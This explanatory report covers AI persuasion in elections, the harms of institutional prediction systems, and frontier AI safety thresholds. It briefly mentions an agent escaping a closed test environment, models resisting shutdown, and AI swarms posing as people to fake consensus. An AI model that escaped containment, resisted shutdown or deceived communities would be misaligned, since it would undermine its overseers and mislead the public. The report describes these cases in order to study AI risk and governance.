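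The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, seized Cambridge Analytica's computers and reported its conclusions to a parliamentary committee in October 2020. It found that the company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available software. The company's models had some success with the people whose data it had used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. In internal messages, some of its staff doubted that the predictions were reliable. The regulator also found no significant work by the company on the 2016 Brexit referendum beyond early discussions with the UK Independence Party.

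Data was misused, and the regulator had fined Facebook £500,000 for its part. The regulator's investigators could not measure how many votes the adverts had changed because they had no comparison group. But the doubts inside Cambridge Analytica make its sales claims hard to believe. Those doubts are also consistent with later research, which found that Facebook data reveal personality only roughly and that tailoring a message to the recipient adds little to its effect.

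### The warnings of 2024

Before the 2024 US presidential election, experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud (The Fulcrum, *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats*, 2026). The American Prospect (2026) describes an expected "AI apocalypse" that never came. The best-known fake, a robocall before the New Hampshire primary that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told people to save their votes for November, had limited impact.

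*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines cases that WIRED magazine collected from around the world. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive anyone. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from their government. Most of the deceptive fakes would have been cheap to make without AI, by hiring an impersonator or putting a false caption on an old video.

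Simon and Altay (2025) similarly argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that producing more false content would change few minds, because its influence was never limited by supply. People who want misinformation can already find more than they have time to read, and most other people see little of it.

Both reviews are persuasive about the images and recordings from 2024. They rely on cases that somebody noticed, so they could miss fakes sent in private messages. However, a fake would have to spread widely to change many votes, which would make it harder to miss. The reviews provide much less evidence about conversations with AI.

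### The 2026 midterms

By the November 2026 midterms, AI was a normal part of American campaigning. Groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in those elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, which cites the journalism institute Poynter. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the adverts.

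The $137 million spent on AI-made political adverts covers very different uses of AI. Some campaigns only used it to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, while others invented events. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an advert that the Republican Ken Paxton ran in the Texas Senate race. In it, a fabricated version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a speech about God and gender. PolitiFact reports that an outside group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six more AI adverts mocking Talarico within several days.

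Most of these adverts didn't tell viewers that they used AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted them three times during the year.

| Count | AI adverts found | Spending on them | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | 48% |
| September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million | under 30% |

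The May figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and its September release, and the October figures come from Rogelberg. The true rate of disclosure was probably even lower, because the project's staff found adverts partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which makes labelled adverts easier to find (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026).

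Many of the adverts without labels didn't legally need them. More than 30 states had passed laws on AI in political adverts by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), but no federal law requires a label. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, most of the state laws apply only to adverts showing a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, and many apply only if the maker intended harm, so they wouldn't cover an AI-generated handshake.

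Republicans lost heavily in the midterms, and Talarico won in Texas despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

The losses show that buying more AI adverts isn't enough to win, but not that the adverts had no effect. Without them, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if the adverts annoyed people enough to help him. Campaigns didn't choose at random where to run the adverts, so comparing places with many adverts to places with few would mostly show which races the parties considered important.

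A more ordinary reason to expect small effects is that a 30-second advert made with AI is still an advert, and experiments find that conventional adverts barely change how people feel about candidates. AI makes adverts cheaper to produce, which helps a poor campaign more than a rich one. The midterms were therefore a large-scale test of cheap video, and they provide almost no evidence about how well AI persuades people in conversation.

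### Making a view look popular

AI might also influence voters by making a view seem widely shared, without winning any arguments. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of large groups of AI agents posing as people. Each agent would keep its own name, history and writing style, join real online communities and adapt to replies, while the group worked towards a shared goal. Community members might then adopt a view, or keep quiet about their own, because everyone around them seemed to agree.

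A few fake accounts could distort how a whole community sees local opinion. Suppose a town's online group has 400 members, of whom 20 post regularly and the rest only read. If 15 convincing fake accounts joined and posted regularly, they would make up 43% of the regular posters. Even if none of them argued well, the 380 members who only read would get a false picture of what their neighbours think.

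Experiments confirm that people respond to false signs of popularity. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some new comments on a news site a single fake positive vote and others a fake negative one. The positive vote raised comments' final scores by 25% on average, while other users corrected the negative votes. Salganik and Watts repeated the experiment with unknown songs, this time showing listeners a reversed popularity ranking. Many songs that falsely appeared popular became more popular, although the best songs gradually recovered. Both studies measured minor choices that people made within seconds, whereas a vote in a general election usually reflects loyalties built over years.

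Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to pose as Americans on Twitter before the 2016 election. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from almost 1,500 Americans with the agency's posts they could have seen, and found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the most exposed were mainly committed Republicans. The study did not assign exposure at random, so it could have missed a small effect, and it covered only Twitter.

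States have begun to automate this work. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian operation that used AI-assisted software, called Meliorator, to create fictitious people on the social network X. An editor at the state broadcaster RT had led the software's development, and an officer of Russia's security service later ran a group that used it. Investigators identified 968 accounts, many posing as Americans, that posted in support of Russia's war in Ukraine. The case shows intent and some technical ability, but it provides no evidence that the accounts changed anyone's opinion.

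Meliorator also falls short of what Schroeder and colleagues describe. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about risks in Africa, distinguishes true swarms from groups of fake personas that people still largely direct. Memory, planning and consistent personas already exist as separate components, but the paper finds no proof that anyone has widely deployed fully autonomous swarms.

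That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a successful swarm would be hard to tell apart from a real crowd. But an operation also has to reach real people. Accounts that mostly talk to each other can produce thousands of posts that almost no one else sees, and new accounts usually start without followers. Small communities, such as the town's group, may be more exposed than national debates, where fake accounts would have to compete with politicians, journalists and millions of genuine users.

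### Votes, turnout and trust

Vote shares don't always show harm to an election. Persuading an opponent's supporter to switch changes the lead by two votes, while getting one's own supporter to the polls, or keeping an opponent's supporter at home, changes it by one. The New Hampshire robocall was an attempt to keep people at home. AI may be better at mobilising supporters than at converting opponents, since most of the extra signatures in the petition experiments came from people who already agreed with the cause. But signing an online petition during a paid survey takes much less effort than going out to vote.

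Trust can fall without affecting who wins. If a candidate leads by 52% to 48% and one in twenty supporters on each side decides not to vote, the result is still 52% to 48%. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan Media Project, told Fortune that voters may decide they can't know what to believe and stop believing anything. He also expects candidates to spend more time correcting falsehoods and less explaining their policies. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports similar worries among other experts. This doubt makes the liar's dividend possible, but none of these comments is evidence that AI has reduced trust or turnout in an actual election.

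Suspicion of election manipulation can itself do a lot of damage, as it did in Romania. In December 2024 the country's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies reported that coordinated TikTok accounts had promoted Călin Georgescu, the little-known candidate who came first. Nobody has established how many votes the accounts changed, or that AI played an important part. Romania still had to rerun the election, and many of Georgescu's voters believed that the authorities had stolen it.

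### Data that would settle the question

Campaigns could measure reach, effect and persistence in one experiment. A campaign would invite many randomly chosen voters to chat with its AI, and the share who accepted would be the reach. It would then randomly assign those who accepted to discuss either the candidate or something unrelated. To measure the effect and how much of it lasted, the campaign would ask both groups which candidate they support, soon after the chat and again on election day, and compare their answers.

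Holding the lottery among people who accept the invitation keeps the experiment small enough to be practical. If 5 points of the effect remain on election day, about 1,600 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing all invited voters with voters who weren't invited would require nearly four million people in each group, because the effect would be diluted to 0.1 points if only 2% accepted.

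American voter records show who voted but not for whom. Researchers could check turnout against these records but would have to rely on surveys for people's choices. They could instead randomise whole voting districts and compare the official vote counts, but this would require many districts and a campaign with wide reach.

Social media companies hold the data on coordinated accounts. When they remove a network, they could report how many real people saw its posts, and how often, instead of how many accounts it had. They could also hide suspected accounts from a random half of users before removing the accounts, then survey both groups about their own views and what they think other people believe. A difference between the groups would be the first direct evidence that fabricated consensus works in politics.

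The most useful figure for chatbots would be the share of users in each state who discuss an election in the months before it. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors who regularly ask the same questions could notice when the answers start to favor one side.

Campaigns have less reason to cooperate. A party with a chatbot that wins votes would want to keep it from its opponents, and a company selling one that doesn't work would be unlikely to publish the results.

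## What happens when institutions act on predictions about people

Banks, schools, courts and tax offices act on predictions about individuals, and a wrong prediction can lead to someone being refused a loan or losing their liberty or home. A political campaign does less harm when it misjudges how a voter will respond to a leaflet, because it only wastes postage. The decisions of banks, courts and similar institutions can also change the outcome they predicted, which makes it hard to tell whether the prediction was right.

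### Predictions that change the outcome

Long before computers made such forecasts, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

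Their main example is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 12% of a group would default at the ordinary rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the real risk:

actual default rate = 12% + 0.4 × predicted default rate

If the bank predicts that 12% of borrowers will default, 16.8% do. It retrains its model on the new data and predicts 16.8%, and 18.7% default. After a few more rounds, the predicted and actual default rates both reach 20%. An auditor would find that the model's forecasts match the records exactly, although the forecasts cause 8 of the 20 percentage points.

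Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Their central definition is the performative risk, the average error of a model once an institution is using it:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for a person's data and outcome, and ℓ for the penalty for a wrong prediction. D(θ) is the population that results from using the model, so it changes with the model. Ordinary machine learning treats the population as fixed.

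A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest error. In the example, the average squared error is 0.16 when the bank predicts 20%. If the bank predicted that nobody would default, 12% would, and the error would be 0.12. Retraining may also never produce a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it will if outcomes respond mildly enough to the model and some technical conditions hold. Otherwise the predictions can swing back and forth, as when a navigation app sends every driver to the empty road and jams it.

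Acting on a prediction can make it wrong. This is useful when a school tutors pupils who are likely to drop out and most of them graduate, even though the warnings then look mistaken. The danger is that a prediction of low risk may lead an institution to withdraw the help that kept the risk low. One algorithm predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to return to hospital, but only because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care. If a hospital gave them less care because of their low risk scores, more of them would return and the scores would soon be wrong.

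Accuracy is therefore a poor goal by itself. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, however much the predictions influence the data, but shows that they are often undesirable. The borrowers, for instance, would be better off if the bank kept wrongly predicting 12%.

### Knowing who will fail and knowing what would help

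In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the broadest case against using such predictions. "Predictive optimization" is their name for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. From the roughly 50 uses mentioned earlier, they chose eight to study closely, including tools for bail, hiring and child protection.

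Their most important objection is that predicting who will fail doesn't show what would help. Suppose a school can tutor 100 pupils. One group of 100 has an 80% risk of leaving, mostly because their families are about to move away, and tutoring would lower the risk to 78%. Another 100 have a 40% risk because they are failing mathematics, and tutoring would lower it to 20%. If the school chose pupils by a perfectly accurate risk score, it would tutor the first group and prevent two departures, although tutoring the second group would prevent 20.

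Wang and colleagues identify six other recurring flaws.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| The model predicts a stand-in for what matters | A tool for choosing patients who need extra care predicted their medical costs, which can be low because people have trouble getting treatment |
| The training data come from somewhere else | In some places that use one US bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detain too many people |
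| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, had 137 inputs but did about as well as a formula with two |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose scores mean the same for both can't also have equal rates of false alarms |
| People can't challenge the decision | None of the eight tools seemed to offer a satisfactory way to do so |
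| People adapt to the model | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their own |

They conclude that such a system is illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws. This burden of proof is reasonable when a decision can put someone in jail, and they accept that it matters much less for a travel advert. But much of their evidence about the eight tools is partial or circumstantial. They also judge the tools mainly against what the developers promised, while a court or school has to compare the tools with the people who would otherwise decide.

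### Wisconsin's warning system

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave its schools a score for each pupil's risk of dropping out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 pupils who received scores at around age 13. The scores ranked them fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

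To find out whether the high-risk label helped, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly alike apart from the label. Those with the label were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate, but the margin of error ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the system may have had no effect. It may also have done a lot of good, since 5 points is roughly the difference between a below-average Wisconsin school and a very good one. The comparison is also weak evidence about pupils far from the cut-off, including those at the highest risk.

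One possible reason for the uncertain result is that schools didn't know what to do with the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not prescribe how schools should act on them or systematically record what schools did.

The schools may not have needed individual scores. The researchers trained a second model using only facts about schools and districts, such as local income. Of the 11% of pupils it ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated, compared with 61% of the 11% chosen by a model that also had individual data. Graduation rates in both groups had plenty of room to improve. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts, so finding pupils who needed help was relatively easy.

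Choosing pupils for help by school, rather than by individual score, would miss struggling pupils in good schools. The claim that it would work as well also assumes that help has the same effect on pupils chosen either way, which nobody has tested. But choosing by school allows other kinds of help, such as smaller classes, and avoids a fault in the individual scores. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, the system predicted a chance of about 35% for White pupils and about 60% for others. A school that helped pupils with the lowest predicted chances first would have reached the White pupils before the others.

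### The Dutch benefits scandal

Wrong predictions could ruin people in the Netherlands, whereas in Wisconsin they usually led to a missed or unnecessary offer of help. From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the authorities immediately suspended payments to parents with high scores, and that an official then investigated these parents without being able to see why their scores were high. Not having Dutch nationality raised a parent's score.

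An official could treat a missing signature as fraud and demand back all the benefits the family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. If parents labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence and refused to let them pay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

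Wang and colleagues put too much of the blame on the algorithm when they write that it wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of a scandal that also involved harsh laws. Officials also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of the fraud checks. The number of victims is uncertain too. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that, according to sources of the newspaper NRC, the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The ministry says nobody can know this without reassessing every file.

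The main problem was that officials treated honest mistakes as fraud. The model scored the risk that an application contained errors, so it would not have solved this problem even if it had identified every faulty form.

Compensation has been slow and expensive. Its budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. In November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is also liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, as three members of parliament note in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

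### Whether a modest prediction can beat a judge

The best argument for using predictions is that people are bad at making them. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on past bail cases in New York City, where judges had to decide whether defendants were likely to miss court. The algorithm was only moderately accurate, with an AUC of about 0.7, but judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

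Comparing the algorithm fairly with judges is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on some judges being much more lenient than others, although they see similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, had the algorithm choose which of them to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. They estimated that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates.

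Bail decisions suit prediction unusually well. In an earlier article, Kleinberg and colleagues compared such problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires a forecast of rain but no theory of what causes it. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real problem like this. Jailing defendants comes close, because it stops them from skipping court. But they can also lose their jobs, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail makes people more likely to reoffend.

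Courts that consider only whom to jail can also overlook better options. In another New York study, published in 2020, Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that text message reminders reduced missed court dates by 21%. Courts can send these reminders to everyone without predicting who will miss a date.

The New York gains also came from a simulation in which judges followed the algorithm. Kentucky has required its judges to consider risk scores since 2011. Megan Stevenson (2018) analysed more than a million cases there and found that the law led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial both rose.

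The Kentucky judges could ignore the scores, so this doesn't refute Kleinberg and colleagues. But it shows that an institution can get better predictions without making better decisions. The case for the algorithm is therefore strongest where it replaces poor guesses, the decision would be made anyway, and people can appeal.

### Prediction as a tool of state control

Courts and schools at least claim to care about their mistakes. Some governments face few consequences for wrongly suspecting people, so they can use predictions that would be too inaccurate for a court. High rates of false alarms are common even in ordinary welfare checks. Denmark used an algorithm to look for people claiming benefits after moving abroad, and Amnesty International found that 90% of the cases the algorithm opened involved no fraud, as reported by Fortune (2024). The algorithm may still be much better than random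 checks, and whether it does serious harm depends on what happens to the people it wrongly flags.

In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, being flagged by a police data platform could lead to detention. According to government documents leaked in 2019, the platform combined data from many sources and listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training, and arrested another 706. According to Human Rights Watch, the platform treated behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door as suspicious.

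More recent examples come from democracies. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that at least 33 UK police forces had used tools to predict crime. Most of these tools made predictions about places, but 11 forces had used them on individuals. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department was starting to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of apparent Hamas supporters. When such a programme wrongly flags a student, the student suffers nearly all the harm. Little is publicly known about how accurate these systems are.

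Suppose a city has a million adults, of whom 1,000 would organise protests. A system that correctly flags 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would list about 51,000 people, fewer than 2% of them organisers. The police couldn't follow all of them, but the government could deny them all passports. If better prediction cut the rate of false alarms to 0.5%, the list would shrink to about 5,900 people, 15% of them organisers, and watching each person would become much more practical.

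The better system would spare about 45,000 innocent people and still make repression more effective, because it would cost less and the government would anger fewer people who might otherwise have stayed loyal. But even a crude system can discourage dissent, since people who don't know what will get them flagged may avoid anything unusual.

Such a government would also struggle to learn whether its predictions were right. Someone in detention can't organise a protest, so every detention seems to have prevented one. Kleinberg and colleagues could compare lenient and strict judges, but no such comparison is possible when the police detain everyone on their list.

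### Whether harm grows with accuracy

The effect of more accurate predictions depends on what the institution is trying to do. If a school wants to help pupils or a court wants to avoid needless detention, better predictions should reduce harm, provided that staff know how to act on them. In the Dutch case, the harm came mainly from harsh penalties and from officials who treated a risk score as grounds for suspicion. Cantrell and colleagues found that most life outcomes are hard to predict, so errors will remain common.

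A more accurate tool can also do more harm if staff trust it too much to check its results carefully. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 300 families a year, and sceptical staff clear 200 of them. The agency then buys a better tool that wrongly flags only 150. If staff trust the new tool and clear only 30, the number of families wrongly punished rises from 100 to 120. An agency can guard against this by having staff investigate some randomly chosen families without seeing their scores.

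No such check would help if the institution's aim is itself harmful. If a government wants to silence its critics, more accurate predictions do more harm because they help it find more critics.

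## At what point a capability should count as dangerous

Most leading AI companies now publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would be too risky to release without extra protection. Developers largely agree on thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research, but they disagree about persuasion.

### How a threshold works

A threshold has three parts: a description of an ability, a test for it, and the safeguards a company must have once a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers hacking and two areas of science, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High would significantly increase an existing danger, so OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical would create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while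 developing it.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known weapons | Helps experts create dangerous new threats, or completes the whole process unattended |
| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

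OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It may then add slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. To find out what a determined attacker could achieve, the company tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools. It treats the result as a minimum, because somebody may later get more out of the same model. A group of senior staff then recommends what to do, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

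OpenAI may also weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly and remains more protective than the competitor. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the framework includes very little about the tests themselves and doesn't specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI's rule was to halt development until it had specified them.

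OpenAI faced that problem in 2026 with its model Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August Astra was close to the Critical level for hacking, and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and adding monitoring that used about 20% more computing power. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level and that it needed stronger safeguards. The threshold therefore led to more testing and protection, but OpenAI was also changing the rules just as its own model was about to trigger them.

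### Biology and AI research

Several developers have acted as if their models had reached a threshold for dangerous biological capability. Anthropic added safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so for ChatGPT agent in July. Both called this a precaution, since neither had firm evidence that its model could help a novice cause serious biological harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level, which it sets below the threshold.

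OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which describes how the company meets its legal duties, confirms that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. This is sensible for biology, because nobody can safely run the experiment that would show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

The same abilities are useful to scientists. An AI that could run a laboratory unattended would help develop medicines, but OpenAI's Critical level for biology describes much the same ability applied to a weapon. OpenAI expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from the areas it tracks. It therefore designs its safeguards to stop particular people and requests, for instance by refusing dangerous questions, watching for misuse and limiting some access to trusted users.

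The thresholds for AI research are harder to test because they depend on how fast a whole company works. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to speed up at least 80% of the work to make research five times as fast. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how much faster the research went. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon reach its own threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its latest model, lists tests for both levels in biology but only for the High level in AI research.

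### Different decisions about persuasion

In its first framework, a trial version from 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked risks and graded models on it from low to critical. It dropped the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion didn't meet the framework's criteria. The framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's decision depended largely on this definition, since an AI that swung a national election might do enormous harm without meeting it.

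OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company does about persuasion instead. OpenAI sets rules for how its models should behave, restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse. It also thinks many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and supports technical standards and laws for labelling where content came from. These labels might help people recognise a fake video, but they would do little about a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate.

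Fortune (2025) reports that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. His objection also matters for persuasion, because further training is one of the most effective ways researchers have found to make a model more persuasive.

Five months later Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for what it calls harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company kept the threshold in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework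 v3.1*.

Google DeepMind (2026) still describes this threshold as "exploratory", but it has developed a way to test for it. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a model told to steer them, a model without that explicit instruction, or material without AI. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again and give participants a chance to act. They assess both how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts it. This method is much closer to the published persuasion experiments than to a biology quiz, and it costs far more than an automated test.

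The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code covers attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, on the grounds that these could undermine democracy and fundamental rights. Such decision-makers would include a small committee like the one the AI manipulates in *AI 2027*. Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

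Because OpenAI uses the code, it has had to address harmful manipulation again after removing that risk from its own framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets severity levels for the other three risks but none for harmful manipulation. The company says its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is partly right for influence operations, because monitoring can reveal that 500 accounts belong to one operator, which no test of the model would show. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, and nobody can monitor a model that an operator has downloaded.

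OpenAI has not returned persuasion to its list of tracked capabilities since then. The tracked capabilities in its November 2026 document on GPT-6.2 are still biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

### What the EU bans outright

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain uses of AI regardless of the model's size. Among other things, it bans systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause bans harmful systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

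A threshold concerns what a model could do, while Article 5 mostly concerns what people do with a system. A small firm could therefore break the ban with a mediocre chatbot that tricks confused pensioners out of their savings, even though building the most persuasive model in the world might not break it.

The ban would be hard to apply to elections. A voter who changes sides after reading accurate information has made an informed decision. Hidden persuasion, like that in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, is closer to what the law forbids, but a regulator would also have to show significant harm. Voting for a different candidate doesn't obviously harm the voter, although secretly shifting thousands of votes might harm the public.

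Article 5 also restricts some predictions about people by banning certain kinds of social scoring and assessments of whether someone will commit a crime that rely solely on profiling or personality traits. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has a threshold for predicting what people will do. Banning particular uses probably suits prediction better than setting a capability threshold, because a crude system can do great harm if the police detain everyone it flags, and a very accurate one can help a school decide whom to tutor.

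### Whether thresholds suit persuasion

A threshold works best when an ability is rare, depends on the most advanced models and is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Persuasion doesn't fit well, since researchers made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The EU code applies to models that pose a systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A small model trained to persuade could fall well below that line, although the European Commission can also designate models below it as posing a systemic risk.

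The harm from persuasion also depends on how many people a model reaches, which a test of the model can't measure, and it is unclear where to set a threshold. In biology, a threshold can mark the point at which a model removes an obstacle that used to stop people. The persuasive effect of a conversation rises gradually, so there is no obvious reason to act at 12 points and not at 9. One possible threshold is being more persuasive than expert humans. AI has already passed it in typed conversations, but nobody has shown that this changed an election.

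The best defense of thresholds is that they make companies run tests they might otherwise skip. Google DeepMind told Axios that it had developed new tests as part of tracking harmful manipulation. University researchers also measure persuasion, but they usually have to wait until a model is released and may not know how its developer trained it. For example, outsiders couldn't find out why a newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than an older one. A company that tested each version would at least notice such a jump before release.

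This argument supports regular testing more than any particular threshold. A company could publish persuasion test results for every model without promising to act at a certain score. It could also base its duties on reach, for example by checking for political bias more often as its chatbot gains users. Neither measure would stop someone who fine-tunes an open model at home, but a ban on harmful uses would still apply to that person in the EU.

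### A limit on how far AI may surpass people

In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how generally capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared because otherwise a cautious company falls behind. They say OpenAI suffered "a real competitive cost" in September, when it paused work on its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment.

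They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of words, and p is the probability the model gave each word that actually came next, based on the words before it. In practice, models predict pieces of words. If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. A better model has a lower perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is called the pretraining loss because developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from text.

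Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a useful measure while many other tests have become too easy, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and hacking. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is exactly the right measure but prefers it to limits on computing power, since much of AI's progress comes from using that power more efficiently.

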